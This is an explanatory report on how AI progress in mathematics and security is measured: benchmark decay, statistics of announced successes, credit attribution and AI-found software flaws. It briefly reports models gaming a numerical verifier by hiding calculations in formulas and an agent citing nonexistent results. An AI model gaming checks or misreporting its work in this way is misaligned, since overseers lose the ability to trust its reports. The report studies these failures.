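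These items were also cheap to solve. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 in a single run with a limit of $50 per conjecture, and its successful attempts cost $10 on average. Even if every failed attempt used the full $50, the run cost less than $19,000, or at most about $127 per conjecture resolved. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% are about sequences for which the encyclopedia lists no links or references.

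More careful preparation takes more human work. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's library of that name contains 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Half of the open problems come from Erdős's problems, and some are variants of each other. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution, but contributors have still had to correct 291 statements.

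One of these errors was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and all those beyond its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The maintainers often notice such mistakes only when an automated prover finds a surprisingly easy proof or disproof. Even in a sample of 100 statements that the library did not list as open, at least 14 did not match their sources, including four that nobody could prove as written.

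Commissioned problems with custom verifiers, such as those in FrontierMath: Open Problems, need the most specialist work per item. Epoch AI lists payments to mathematicians as its main cost.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to build a similar benchmark, HorizonMath. AI agents searched the literature for candidates, and human experts narrowed the list to 113 problems. Ten are already solved, leaving 103 open. Most of the 113 require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. A program compares the proposed formula's value with the approximation to as many as 20 digits.

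A match is strong evidence but not proof, and a model can cheat by hiding a numerical calculation inside its formula. Wang and colleagues therefore use a language model to reject answers that use forbidden methods. For one version of GPT-5.6 Sol, it rejected 50 answers that had matched the required digits. The AI judge can make mistakes too, so results on these low-cost items are somewhat less certain.

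### How quickly solutions appear

Yao and colleagues collected 110 problems that were resolved in 2026, 34 in the first half of the year and 76 from July to September. The monthly rate rose from about 6 to 25. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 14 of the earlier solutions (41%) and 41 of the later ones (54%). Solutions without key mathematics from AI also became more frequent, though for many of these the solvers disclosed some help from AI. The collection is incomplete, and the researchers looked specifically at public releases of AI solutions, so some of the increase may come from how they searched.

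OpenAI's release of math results on 6 October 2026 came too late for that collection. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

The 372 groups of results from about 4,000 attempted problems suggest a success rate of roughly 9%. The true rate could be lower, because some groups contain partial progress instead of full solutions. It could also be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

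Famous problems were affected too. thezvi repeats a claim that the release covers 90 of the problems on a list of the 500 most important open ones, or 18%. The ranking and many of the solutions still need independent checking.

Some solutions may turn out to be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If a proof fails, the problem is open again, but it is no longer a clean test item. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so a later model could learn the flawed proof and only have to repair it.

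OpenAI's model produced these results during testing. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. Publishing the successes then made hundreds of these problems unsuitable for testing later models.

The table compares how much of several pools has been solved.

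| Pool | Open items at the start | Solved since then | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open | 492 | 147, by one model in one run | 30% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 17, by anyone | 25% |
| First random set from Formal Conjectures | 100 | 14, by anyone | 14% |
| HorizonMath | 103 | 6, by two OpenAI models | 6% |

The random set from Formal Conjectures lost 17 items, but mathematicians had settled three of them before the test began, unnoticed by the library's maintainers. Google DeepMind's own first runs, on modest budgets, solved none of the 100. The shares cover different lengths of time and amounts of effort, so they can't be used to rank the pools by difficulty.

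### A half-life for FrontierMath Erdős

People who plan a benchmark would like to know how long its items will last. If every unsolved item has the same constant chance of being solved each day, the number left falls exponentially, and its half-life is the time until half are gone. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September, and 51 of the 68 conjectures were still unsolved on 29 October, 58 days later. This gives

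half-life = 58 × ln 2 / ln(68/51) ≈ 140 days.

At this rate, 34 conjectures would be left in mid-January 2027 and 17 in early June.

Epoch AI chose the conjectures in August, and counting from 1 August would raise the estimated half-life to about 214 days. The bulk release affects the estimate more. Epoch AI notes on the benchmark's web page that the release solved many of the conjectures at once, but does not say how many. Epoch AI's own attempts had already solved five of the 17, so the release solved at most 12. The following table shows what the half-life would have been without the release.

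| Conjectures lost only because of the release | Solved without it | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 140 days |
| 5 | 12 | 207 days |
| 10 | 7 | 370 days |
| 12 | 5 | 526 days |

If the 17 solutions were independent, the statistical error of the daily rate would be about 24%. But solutions that one company publishes on the same day are not independent, and one such release in 58 days is too little data to estimate how often they happen.

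The company also chooses when to publish. OpenAI claimed in September that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not name them, according to International Business Times Australia. The model may therefore have solved some of the benchmark's conjectures weeks before Epoch AI could count them. If OpenAI had published two months later, the half-life estimated in October would have been longer, even with the same model abilities.

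The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The rate should fall as the easier conjectures are resolved and rise as models improve, and two months of data is too little to separate these effects. A precise half-life is therefore of little use to an organiser, who would do better to plan for losing a quarter of the items in a single day.

### Losses without an AI solution

Benchmarks lose items even when no AI system solves them. Epoch AI explains that the editorial board of Open Problems accepted a problem during development, then had to drop it because mathematicians published a solution. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that other researchers solved two of the open problems in algebraic combinatorics intended for its benchmark during its preparation. Yao and colleagues had to move four open problems from an early version of their benchmark to the solved set, including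 whether the number ζ(5) = 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational.

Other items turn out to be unsuitable. Besides the two problems with unreliable verifiers, Epoch AI has removed one that asked for a counterexample involving stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, a family of numbers from algebra. By mid-September, Epoch AI was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. In March it removed another problem, which an AI system had already solved, because a solution would not have been worth publishing by itself.

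It is sometimes unclear whether to credit AI with solving a problem. In August, Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, a collection of 10,200,960 symmetries. The solvers had worked with AI, and one of them thought it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI. The label affects the count of AI achievements, but the solved problem still cannot be reused as a test item.

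Impossible problems stay in the pool and make up a growing share of it as others are solved. If 10 to 40% of Epoch AI's problems are impossible, as it guesses, that would be 5 to 20 of the 50. After AI systems or people had solved 25 of the others, 20 to 80% of the remaining 25 would be impossible. A model that solved none of these might be weak, or there might be little left to solve. FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open largely avoid this problem because a model can also disprove a conjecture.

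### Renewing an item after its solution

When a problem asks for a new record, organisers can set the latest record as the next target. For example, one HorizonMath problem asks for a table with seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row starts at 0 and increases, and no difference between two numbers in the same row may occur more than once in the whole table. A table with the single row 0, 1, 3 would meet this condition, because the differences are 1, 2 and 3. The aim is to keep the largest number in the table small. The largest number in the best published table is 112, so a model must reach 111 or less.

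Each row of six numbers has 15 differences, so the table needs 105 different positive whole numbers as differences. The largest difference must therefore be at least 105, and so must the largest number in the table. Researchers could break the record at most seven times, by lowering it from 112 to 105 one step at a time. They may not be able to break it even once, since nobody knows whether 111 is possible.

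Wang and colleagues count any improvement on the published record as a success. When GPT-5.4 Pro produced its first verified solutions, they ran it again on the same problems to see whether it could beat the old records by a wider margin. Epoch AI instead retires a problem after the first improvement. A second success may be much easier than the first, even though the new target is stricter, because a later model could start from the published construction and adjust it slightly.

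Some problems belong to a family with other unsolved members. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of four. *Formal Conjectures* lists 668 as the first open case, and the matrix announced in August would settle it. Epoch AI could replace 668 with the next order that has no known matrix. But the method that worked for 668 might also work for the next order with more computing, and a later model could learn it from the published solution. Organisers could reduce this risk by running the published method on the next case and using the case only if the method fails.

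A related question that mathematicians have long studied may be a better replacement for a solved problem. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can be undone by another. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case, which mathematicians had also tried to solve for decades. A variant invented only to make a solved problem harder has no such history, so its difficulty is a guess. Richard Schwartz's Möbius band problem for First Proof was new, but three systems could solve it by adapting his earlier proof.

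Researchers can also use problems solved after a model's training cutoff, as Yao and colleagues do. With this method, faster progress in mathematics produces more items. Of their 110 solved problems, 76 were solved after 30 June, so they can be used to test a model with a June cutoff. The items last only until the next generation of models. All 110 solutions appeared by the end of September, so none of the problems can be used to test a model trained on data up to that date. The October release could supply hundreds of new items, but not for testing OpenAI's models, because models from the same lineage produced the solutions.

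First Proof avoids the public stock altogether by using unpublished results, but it needs new ones for every round.

### Putting a new batch on the old scale

Suppose one model solves 10% of one batch of problems, and a later model solves 10% of a second batch. The later model is better if the second batch is harder, but the scores alone do not show how the batches compare in difficulty.

Designers of school and university tests often solve this problem by including some of the same questions in both tests. If the second group of students does better on the shared questions, it is probably stronger. The designers can then work out how much of the difference in total scores comes from the students and how much from the other questions.

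Open problems are badly suited to this method. A shared question is useful only if some test takers answer it correctly and others do not. If an earlier model has solved an open problem, the solution is probably public, and a later model may have learned it. If no earlier model has solved it, the problem doesn't distinguish between the earlier models. A later model's solution can show that the model has done something new, but not how hard the two batches are.

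Formal Conjectures now has two sets of 100 open problems. The maintainers drew the first at random. They chose the second for its mathematical importance and their confidence in its Lean statements, and removed problems solved in the meantime, so it starts again at 0%. The first set keeps all its original problems, so researchers can track how many are solved over time. But they can't use the 14 solutions in the first set to predict how many to expect in the second, because the sets differ in how they were chosen as well as in age.

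Drawing several random sets on the same day would make them equally difficult on average. But people would keep solving problems in the sets reserved for later, probably the easiest first, so the problems left in a reserved set would be harder on average by the time organisers used it.

HorizonMath's ten calibration problems could serve as shared questions because humans solved them before the benchmark began. The solutions could have been in every model's training data, so comparing models on these problems is less unfair than comparing them on a proof published last month, though later models may have learned the solutions better. The best model has already solved seven of the ten, which leaves little room to measure further progress. With so few questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

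Experts can instead rate the difficulty of both batches. Wang and colleagues assign their open problems to three levels. Problems at the first level can probably be solved with known techniques, those at the second need significant new ideas, and solving one at the third would be a major breakthrough. The results so far fit this order. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three problems at the first level, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved the same three plus three at the second. But six solved problems are too few to confirm the ratings, which the researchers describe as a guide rather than an objective measure. Experts may also judge new problems differently after seeing what AI systems have solved. Epoch AI's tiers are even less suitable for comparing difficulty, since they rate how interesting a solution would be, not how hard it is to find.

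The most direct method is to run an older model on the new batch. If the solutions do not exist yet, neither the old model nor the new one can have learned them, so both are tested under the same conditions. The old model's scores on the two batches also show how the batches compare in difficulty. For a benchmark the size of FrontierMath Erdős with the same $300 limit, this would cost at most $20,400 per model.

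However, this comparison is imprecise when the model solves few problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures in its official run. If it also solved 2 of 68 in a new batch, the batches would look equally hard, but its underlying success rate could still differ between them by a factor of about 14 in either direction, at the 95% confidence level. If it solved 20 in each batch, the factor would be about two.

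Once the developer withdraws the old model, researchers can compare later models with it only by testing each new model alongside its predecessor on the latest batch and linking the results in a chain. The errors accumulate, so if four comparisons each have an independent standard error of 5 percentage points, the whole chain has a standard error of 10. The first and last models may never have attempted the same problem.

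## How much one success proves

If an AI system solves an open problem without human help and the solution is verified, that one success is enough to show that the system can solve such a problem. Estimating how often it solves them also requires knowing how many problems or attempts the successes came from. That rate helps predict the next result only if the next problem resembles the earlier ones.

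Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay that grew out of his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, gives a template for a claim about AI: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. Each "some" marks a detail that a claim can leave open. An announcement of one solved problem specifies the task and the field, but often omits the expense, the supervision and the success rate.

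### What announcements leave out

Tao thinks most of the public evidence about AI's mathematical abilities does not come from controlled experiments. He objects to unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and unknown overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat these objections in their paper on FrontierMath Erdős and add that researchers rarely compare different models on the same problems.

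The cost matters because a solution may come from one cheap attempt or from thousands of expensive ones. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per resolved conjecture by dividing the $300 limit on FrontierMath Erdős by GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate. If they had published only the cheapest success, the reported cost would have been $47.

A proof written entirely by AI can still depend on human guidance that is easy to miss. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind agent helped with a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent first solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample,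 the researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved by itself that it worked.

Prior literature complicates the test even when a problem is open, because a model may need only a small change to a published argument. Peter Sarnak's proposed "AlphaZero Test" would remove most of this help. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture in number theory from its elementary formulation, without any outside data or theory.

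Without a comparison across models, we can't tell whether a success required the newest model or an older one could have achieved it a year earlier. The hypergraph problem is one of the few for which someone has made this comparison.

### One success among many attempts

Suppose a company runs an AI system on 700 open problems, and the system has a 0.5% chance of solving each one. The chance that it fails on all 700 is 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 3%, so the company has a 97% chance of at least one success to announce. The same happens if 700 people each try one problem and only those who succeed post about it. Someone who hears only about a success cannot tell this system from one that solves 30% of problems, because both almost always produce something to announce.

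If the company also says how many attempts were made, readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact interval is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten attempts, and 0.004% to 0.8% for one success in 700.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% for its success rate. If its true rate were at the lower end, it would have had a 2.5% chance of solving two or more. At the upper end, it would have had a 2.5% chance of solving two or fewer. The expected cost per resolution would be about $80,000 at the lower rate and $3,000 at the upper rate, so the estimate of $10,000 is very rough.

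The other four models solved none of the 68, which puts the upper limit for each at about 4.3% (4.4% by the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of attempts). The ranges below these limits overlap GPT-6 Astra's interval, so the official scores alone do not establish that it is the best of the five. If five equally good models had two successes between them, on different conjectures, both would belong to the same model one time in five. Epoch AI's repeated attempts are better evidence, since GPT-6 Astra solved both conjectures every time.

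The next table compares what people can learn from an announcement and from a fixed test. The middle column gives the chance that a system solves at least one of 700 problems and so has a success to announce. The last column gives the chance that it solves exactly 2 of the 68 problems on a fixed test.

| True success rate | At least one success in 700 | Exactly two successes in 68 |
|---|---|---|
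| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 4% |
| 3% | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | about 1 in 80 million |

The figures in the last column come from the binomial formula. For a rate of 3%, the chance is

(68 × 67 / 2) × 0.03² × 0.97⁶⁶ ≈ 0.27.

The chance of solving exactly two is only 27% even at the best-fitting rate, 3%, because the system could also have solved none, one, three or more. Comparing the rates is more useful. Exactly two successes are almost seven times as likely at 3% as at 0.5%, and about 22 million times as likely at 3% as at 30%. The fixed test therefore rules out a rate of 30%, while an announcement of "at least one success" fits 30% as well as 3%.

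### When problems differ in difficulty

These calculations assume that the system is equally likely to solve every problem. That assumption does not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which solved problem 74 every time but never solved most of the other conjectures.

A system with a 3% chance of solving each of 68 problems would solve about two per run on average. So would a system that always solves the same two problems and can never solve the rest. But after 100 attempts at every problem, the first would have solved about 95% of them at least once, while the second would still have solved only two. A 3% score alone therefore doesn't show whether more attempts would be worth the money. GPT-6 Astra seems to be somewhere between these two systems. Its extra attempts produced three further resolutions, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it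 resolved.

Unequal difficulty also changes what the confidence interval means. The system with equal chances would solve nothing in about 13% of its runs, while the other would solve exactly two every time. A real system's score on the same 68 conjectures should therefore vary less between runs than the binomial formula predicts. The interval of 0.4% to 10% is instead an estimate of how well the system would do on a large supply of problems if the 68 were a random sample from it. Bloom chose them by hand, so it is unclear which other problems the interval applies to.

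Predicting an agent's next result requires knowing what kind of problem comes next. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran one agent on three sets of open problems. It resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems (2.5%), 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (9%) and 2 of 4 open problems in algebraic geometry (50%). The last set is so small that the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%. But the difference between the two large sets is too big to be luck, and neither rate would be a safe guide to a problem from a different source.

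### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to every problem they tried. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own arguments in ordinary language, and 212 of its answers passed.

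Mathematicians then graded the 212 answers. They could not clearly mark 12 as right or wrong, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of these 63 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, which often made the problem trivial. The other 13 correctly answered the intended question.

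Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 into four groups:

- Two were new, complete solutions (problems 652 and 1051).
- Two were new solutions to one part of a problem with several parts (654 and 1040).
- Four were correct solutions that Aletheia had apparently worked out itself, but that people later found in earlier work (397, 659, 935 and 1089).
- Five pointed to a solution that was already in the literature (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105).

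An announcement could honestly have used any of the following figures.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 200 graded answers | 32% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| New solution, complete or partial | 4 | 700 problems | 0.6% |
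| New, complete solution | 2 | 700 problems | 0.3% |

None of these figures is a clean success rate on open problems. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check rejected, so some of them may have been correct. Some of the 700 problems were listed as open but had already been solved, and others were misstated. With these reservations, the exact confidence interval for 4 successes in 700 is 0.2% to 1.5%. A system of this kind could therefore produce a success for its developer to announce from almost any large batch of problems.

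Even the number of successes depends partly on who grades the solutions. Problem 1051 asks whether a certain infinite series must have an irrational sum if its terms shrink fast enough. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution, and four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because it cited unnamed "standard comparison theorems" to justify an important step. They never agreed, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from a later run instead.

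Feng and colleagues report that, in their experts' opinion, none of the four new results would merit a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises. The problems had probably stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They add that people who say AI speeds up mathematics tend to leave out the time spent checking wrong answers. In their own project, the longest step was finding out whether the correct answers were new and addressed the intended problem.

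### The agent that resolved 9 of 353 statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided most of the grading by using Lean. In the spring of 2026, they reported running their agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on every Erdős problem statement then available in the Formal Conjectures library. The agent stopped working on a statement after 3,000 rounds without a proof. It resolved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5% (exact 95% confidence interval 1.2% to 4.8%).

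The reported cost is a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent attempted 39 statements for every one it resolved, so if failed searches cost about as much as successful ones, each success cost about 39 times the reported figure.

The denominator, 353, is the number of statements, and some problems have several. Adamczewski and Bloom re-examined the nine successes and found that they belong to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. It had settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both remain open. The answer to problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The agent disproved one reading and proved another, and a third is still open. The proofs were correct, but "nine open Erdős problems" overstated what they proved.

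After the main test, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a simpler agent on the nine statements. It solved all of them, although at a higher cost on the harder ones, so the more elaborate design was not essential for these nine. But the researchers had selected the nine after another agent had solved them, so the result does not show that the simpler agent has the same success rate on open problems. To estimate its rate, they would have had to run it on all 353 statements or on a random sample.

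In a random sample of failures, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma that was nearly the same as the original statement. In other attempts, it relied on supposedly well-known results that did not exist. Lean rejected these attempts automatically, but a tired human referee might have missed the gaps.

### Solutions that turn out to be old

People may announce a discovery and then learn that someone else made it long before. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that "open" on Bloom's website means in practice that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and told other students it was a beautiful problem. He eventually found that Szemerédi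 had solved it in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems website listed as open. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Most of this help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input.

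Problem 397 shows how thoroughly a success can lose its novelty. It concerns central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose k things from 2k. The first few are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to get the same product from two sets of these numbers with no number in common. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. One example is

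20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49),

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 things from 100. Before Feng and colleagues published this, other people obtained the same solution with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Then somebody noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team. A commenter on an online forum had called that question "too easy".

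An earlier solution reduces a success's value to mathematicians more than its value as evidence of the system's ability. For problem 935, Aletheia used the same construction that Wouter van Doorn had posted in a comment on a related problem less than three weeks earlier. The comment appeared after the training cutoff of Aletheia's underlying model, and the logs show that the agent never opened the page. Feng and colleagues therefore reclassified the result as a rediscovery. Because Aletheia found the construction without seeing the comment, the result is still nearly as good evidence of its ability as a new one would have been.

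Problem 1089 is harder to interpret. Its answer was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were answering a question of Erdős. Aletheia never cited that paper, but it mentioned the sequel many times in its logs. Feng and colleagues call this a likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without naming the source.

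Such corrections tend to reduce the number of discoveries. Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but further literature searches and comments from outside experts reduced the number to four. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. The researchers regard even their published classification as an upper limit on novelty, because they may have missed earlier solutions. Readers should expect similar corrections to a newly announced result, especially if few people have worked on the problem.

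A new solution may also follow earlier ideas closely. Feng and colleagues list ten new results on Erdős problems, two of them partial, that AI systems had produced autonomously by early February 2026. Co-author Kevin Barreto, who later worked on the hypergraph problem with Liam Price, was partly responsible for four of the ten and stresses that their arguments stay close to earlier human work.

### Who solved the problem

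A solution can be new and correct while people still disagree about how much of it came from AI. On 11 August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ in FrontierMath: Open Problems as solved by humans. At the time, it credited AI only if the core ideas had unambiguously come from AI, and it relied heavily on the solvers' own accounts. One solver saw no sharp line between the human and AI contributions, and another said people had made some of the key mathematical choices.

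The next day, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI, although three people had worked on it with Claude. Epoch AI called this provisional and said it would change the decision if the team reported that humans had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to several older entries. It recommends counting problems with this label as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories. Before September, they would have counted as human solutions. The number of problems solved by AI could therefore rise without any new mathematics, and a comparison of totals from August and October has to account for this change.

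A count of successes should exclude collaborations between mathematicians and AI if the question is whether AI can replace mathematicians, and include them if the question is how much AI is speeding up mathematics. Neither count shows how often such collaborations fail, because people who spend a month with a model on an open problem and get nowhere rarely write it up.

### The unit distance result

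A landmark result can be informative even if nobody knows the success rate. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that the number is at most a constant times n^(3/2), because any two points have at most two others one unit from both. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs is n raised to an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows.

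On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one, where δ is a fixed positive number. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter, slightly more general proof, which they checked themselves. The problem was well known, and many mathematicians had published partial results on it. Bloom had criticised using Erdős problems as a benchmark because many were neglected or easy, but he and Adamczewski describe the AI solutions to this problem and two other famous ones as a watershed.

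Unreported failures cannot explain away a result like this. Suppose a sceptic believes that a model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of settling a famous conjecture in one attempt. Even if OpenAI had made 1,000 unreported attempts at such conjectures, the sceptic would have put the chance of any success at no more than 0.1%. The disproof is therefore strong evidence against the sceptic's view, even if we don't know exactly how many attempts OpenAI made. But it hardly helps us choose between a 1% and a 10% chance per attempt, because 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success in either case.

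Epoch AI takes a similar position in its overview of FrontierMath: Open Problems. It calls results such as the unit distance disproof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. These landmark results do not show how common such successes are, so Epoch offers its own problems as "something of a 'denominator'". In July 2026, Epoch noted that even the most impressive AI results had so far come from applying known techniques instead of developing new theory.

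For some purposes, a model's success rate matters little. A mathematician who needs one question answered doesn't mind if the model failed on a hundred others, as long as the proof is correct. A company deciding whether to buy access to a model, or a student choosing a career, has more reason to ask how often it succeeds and on what kinds of problems.

Predictions about mathematics as a whole need still more evidence. Jacob Tsimerman, who worked with Alon and colleagues on the shorter proof, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, producing new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that correct solutions to open problems do not by themselves justify this prediction, because mathematicians do much more than prove theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly note that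 their own benchmark measures how well a model solves problems that people have already stated, while in much of research finding the right question is the harder task.

### What a report of one success should state

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, asks authors to disclose the AI tools and computing resources they used. Tao quotes this recommendation with approval. It does not mention failed attempts, which readers need for estimating a rate. A report of a one-off success should therefore state:

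- who chose the problem, whether they chose it before the attempt, and how much earlier work there was on it
- how many other problems the system tried, how many attempts it made at each, and how many failed
- the cost of the successful attempt and of all attempts together
- what people contributed, including hints, corrections and the choice between several answers
- which literature the system could read, who searched for earlier solutions, and how closely the argument follows known work
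- who or what checked the proof, and whether an expert confirmed that the statement is the intended one
- which other models tried the problem under the same conditions, and with what result

Adamczewski and Bloom report most of these facts for GPT-6 Astra's proof of Erdős problem 126, including its cost, how the model did on the other 67 conjectures, and that four other models failed.

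## Unknown software vulnerabilities and safety thresholds

AI developers also test models on unsolved problems in computer security and have delayed or restricted models because of the results. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maintainers do not yet know about.

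An unreported software flaw resembles an open problem. A model's training data may include the faulty code, just as it may include the statement of a conjecture, but it cannot include a description of the flaw. Testers can check a claimed find by running the program and seeing whether it fails as predicted. Once the maintainers fix the flaw and announce it, later models can learn the description from public text.

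Testers cannot write down an unknown software vulnerability in advance, as mathematicians can with an open problem. They can only give a model a program and ask it to find a flaw. If the model fails, the result is ambiguous, because the program may contain no flaw of the required kind, much as some problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems may be impossible. A particular flaw can become a test item only after someone has found it, so any other model that tries it is attempting a problem that has already been solved.

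### Why developers turned to unknown flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that most of the benchmarks Anthropic used for this skill had become too easy for it. It is also hard to tell whether a model worked out an exploit for a published flaw or remembered one. When the team asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Testing models on unknown flaws avoids this problem, and maintainers can repair the flaws they find.

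OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where a model develops exploits for known flaws. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. These dates are after Astra's listed knowledge cutoff of April 2026, so the model should not have seen the flaws in training, but newer models may have. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

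Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's discovery of an unknown flaw "must be genuine". It is genuine in that the model cannot have copied a report, but the model may still have recognised a familiar kind of mistake. The team credits part of such models' success to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

### Finds, candidates and attempts

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on ten fully updated targets, or about 0.14% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level. If the two models were equally good, all ten successes would come from the same model only about once in 500 times, so the result is evidence of a real difference despite the low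 success rate.

In another search, the team ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a serious flaw that people had missed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure is meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

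OpenAI ran its largest search in October 2026 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The run cost $1.2 million, according to the company's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents proposed 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. That is 41% of the proposed flaws. The share of all the kernel's flaws that the agents found is unknown, because nobody knows how many there are.

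According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, only 588 of the 948 finds were previously unknown. The other 360 still show that the agents could write exploits, but they are weaker evidence of discovery because the model might have read about some of them.

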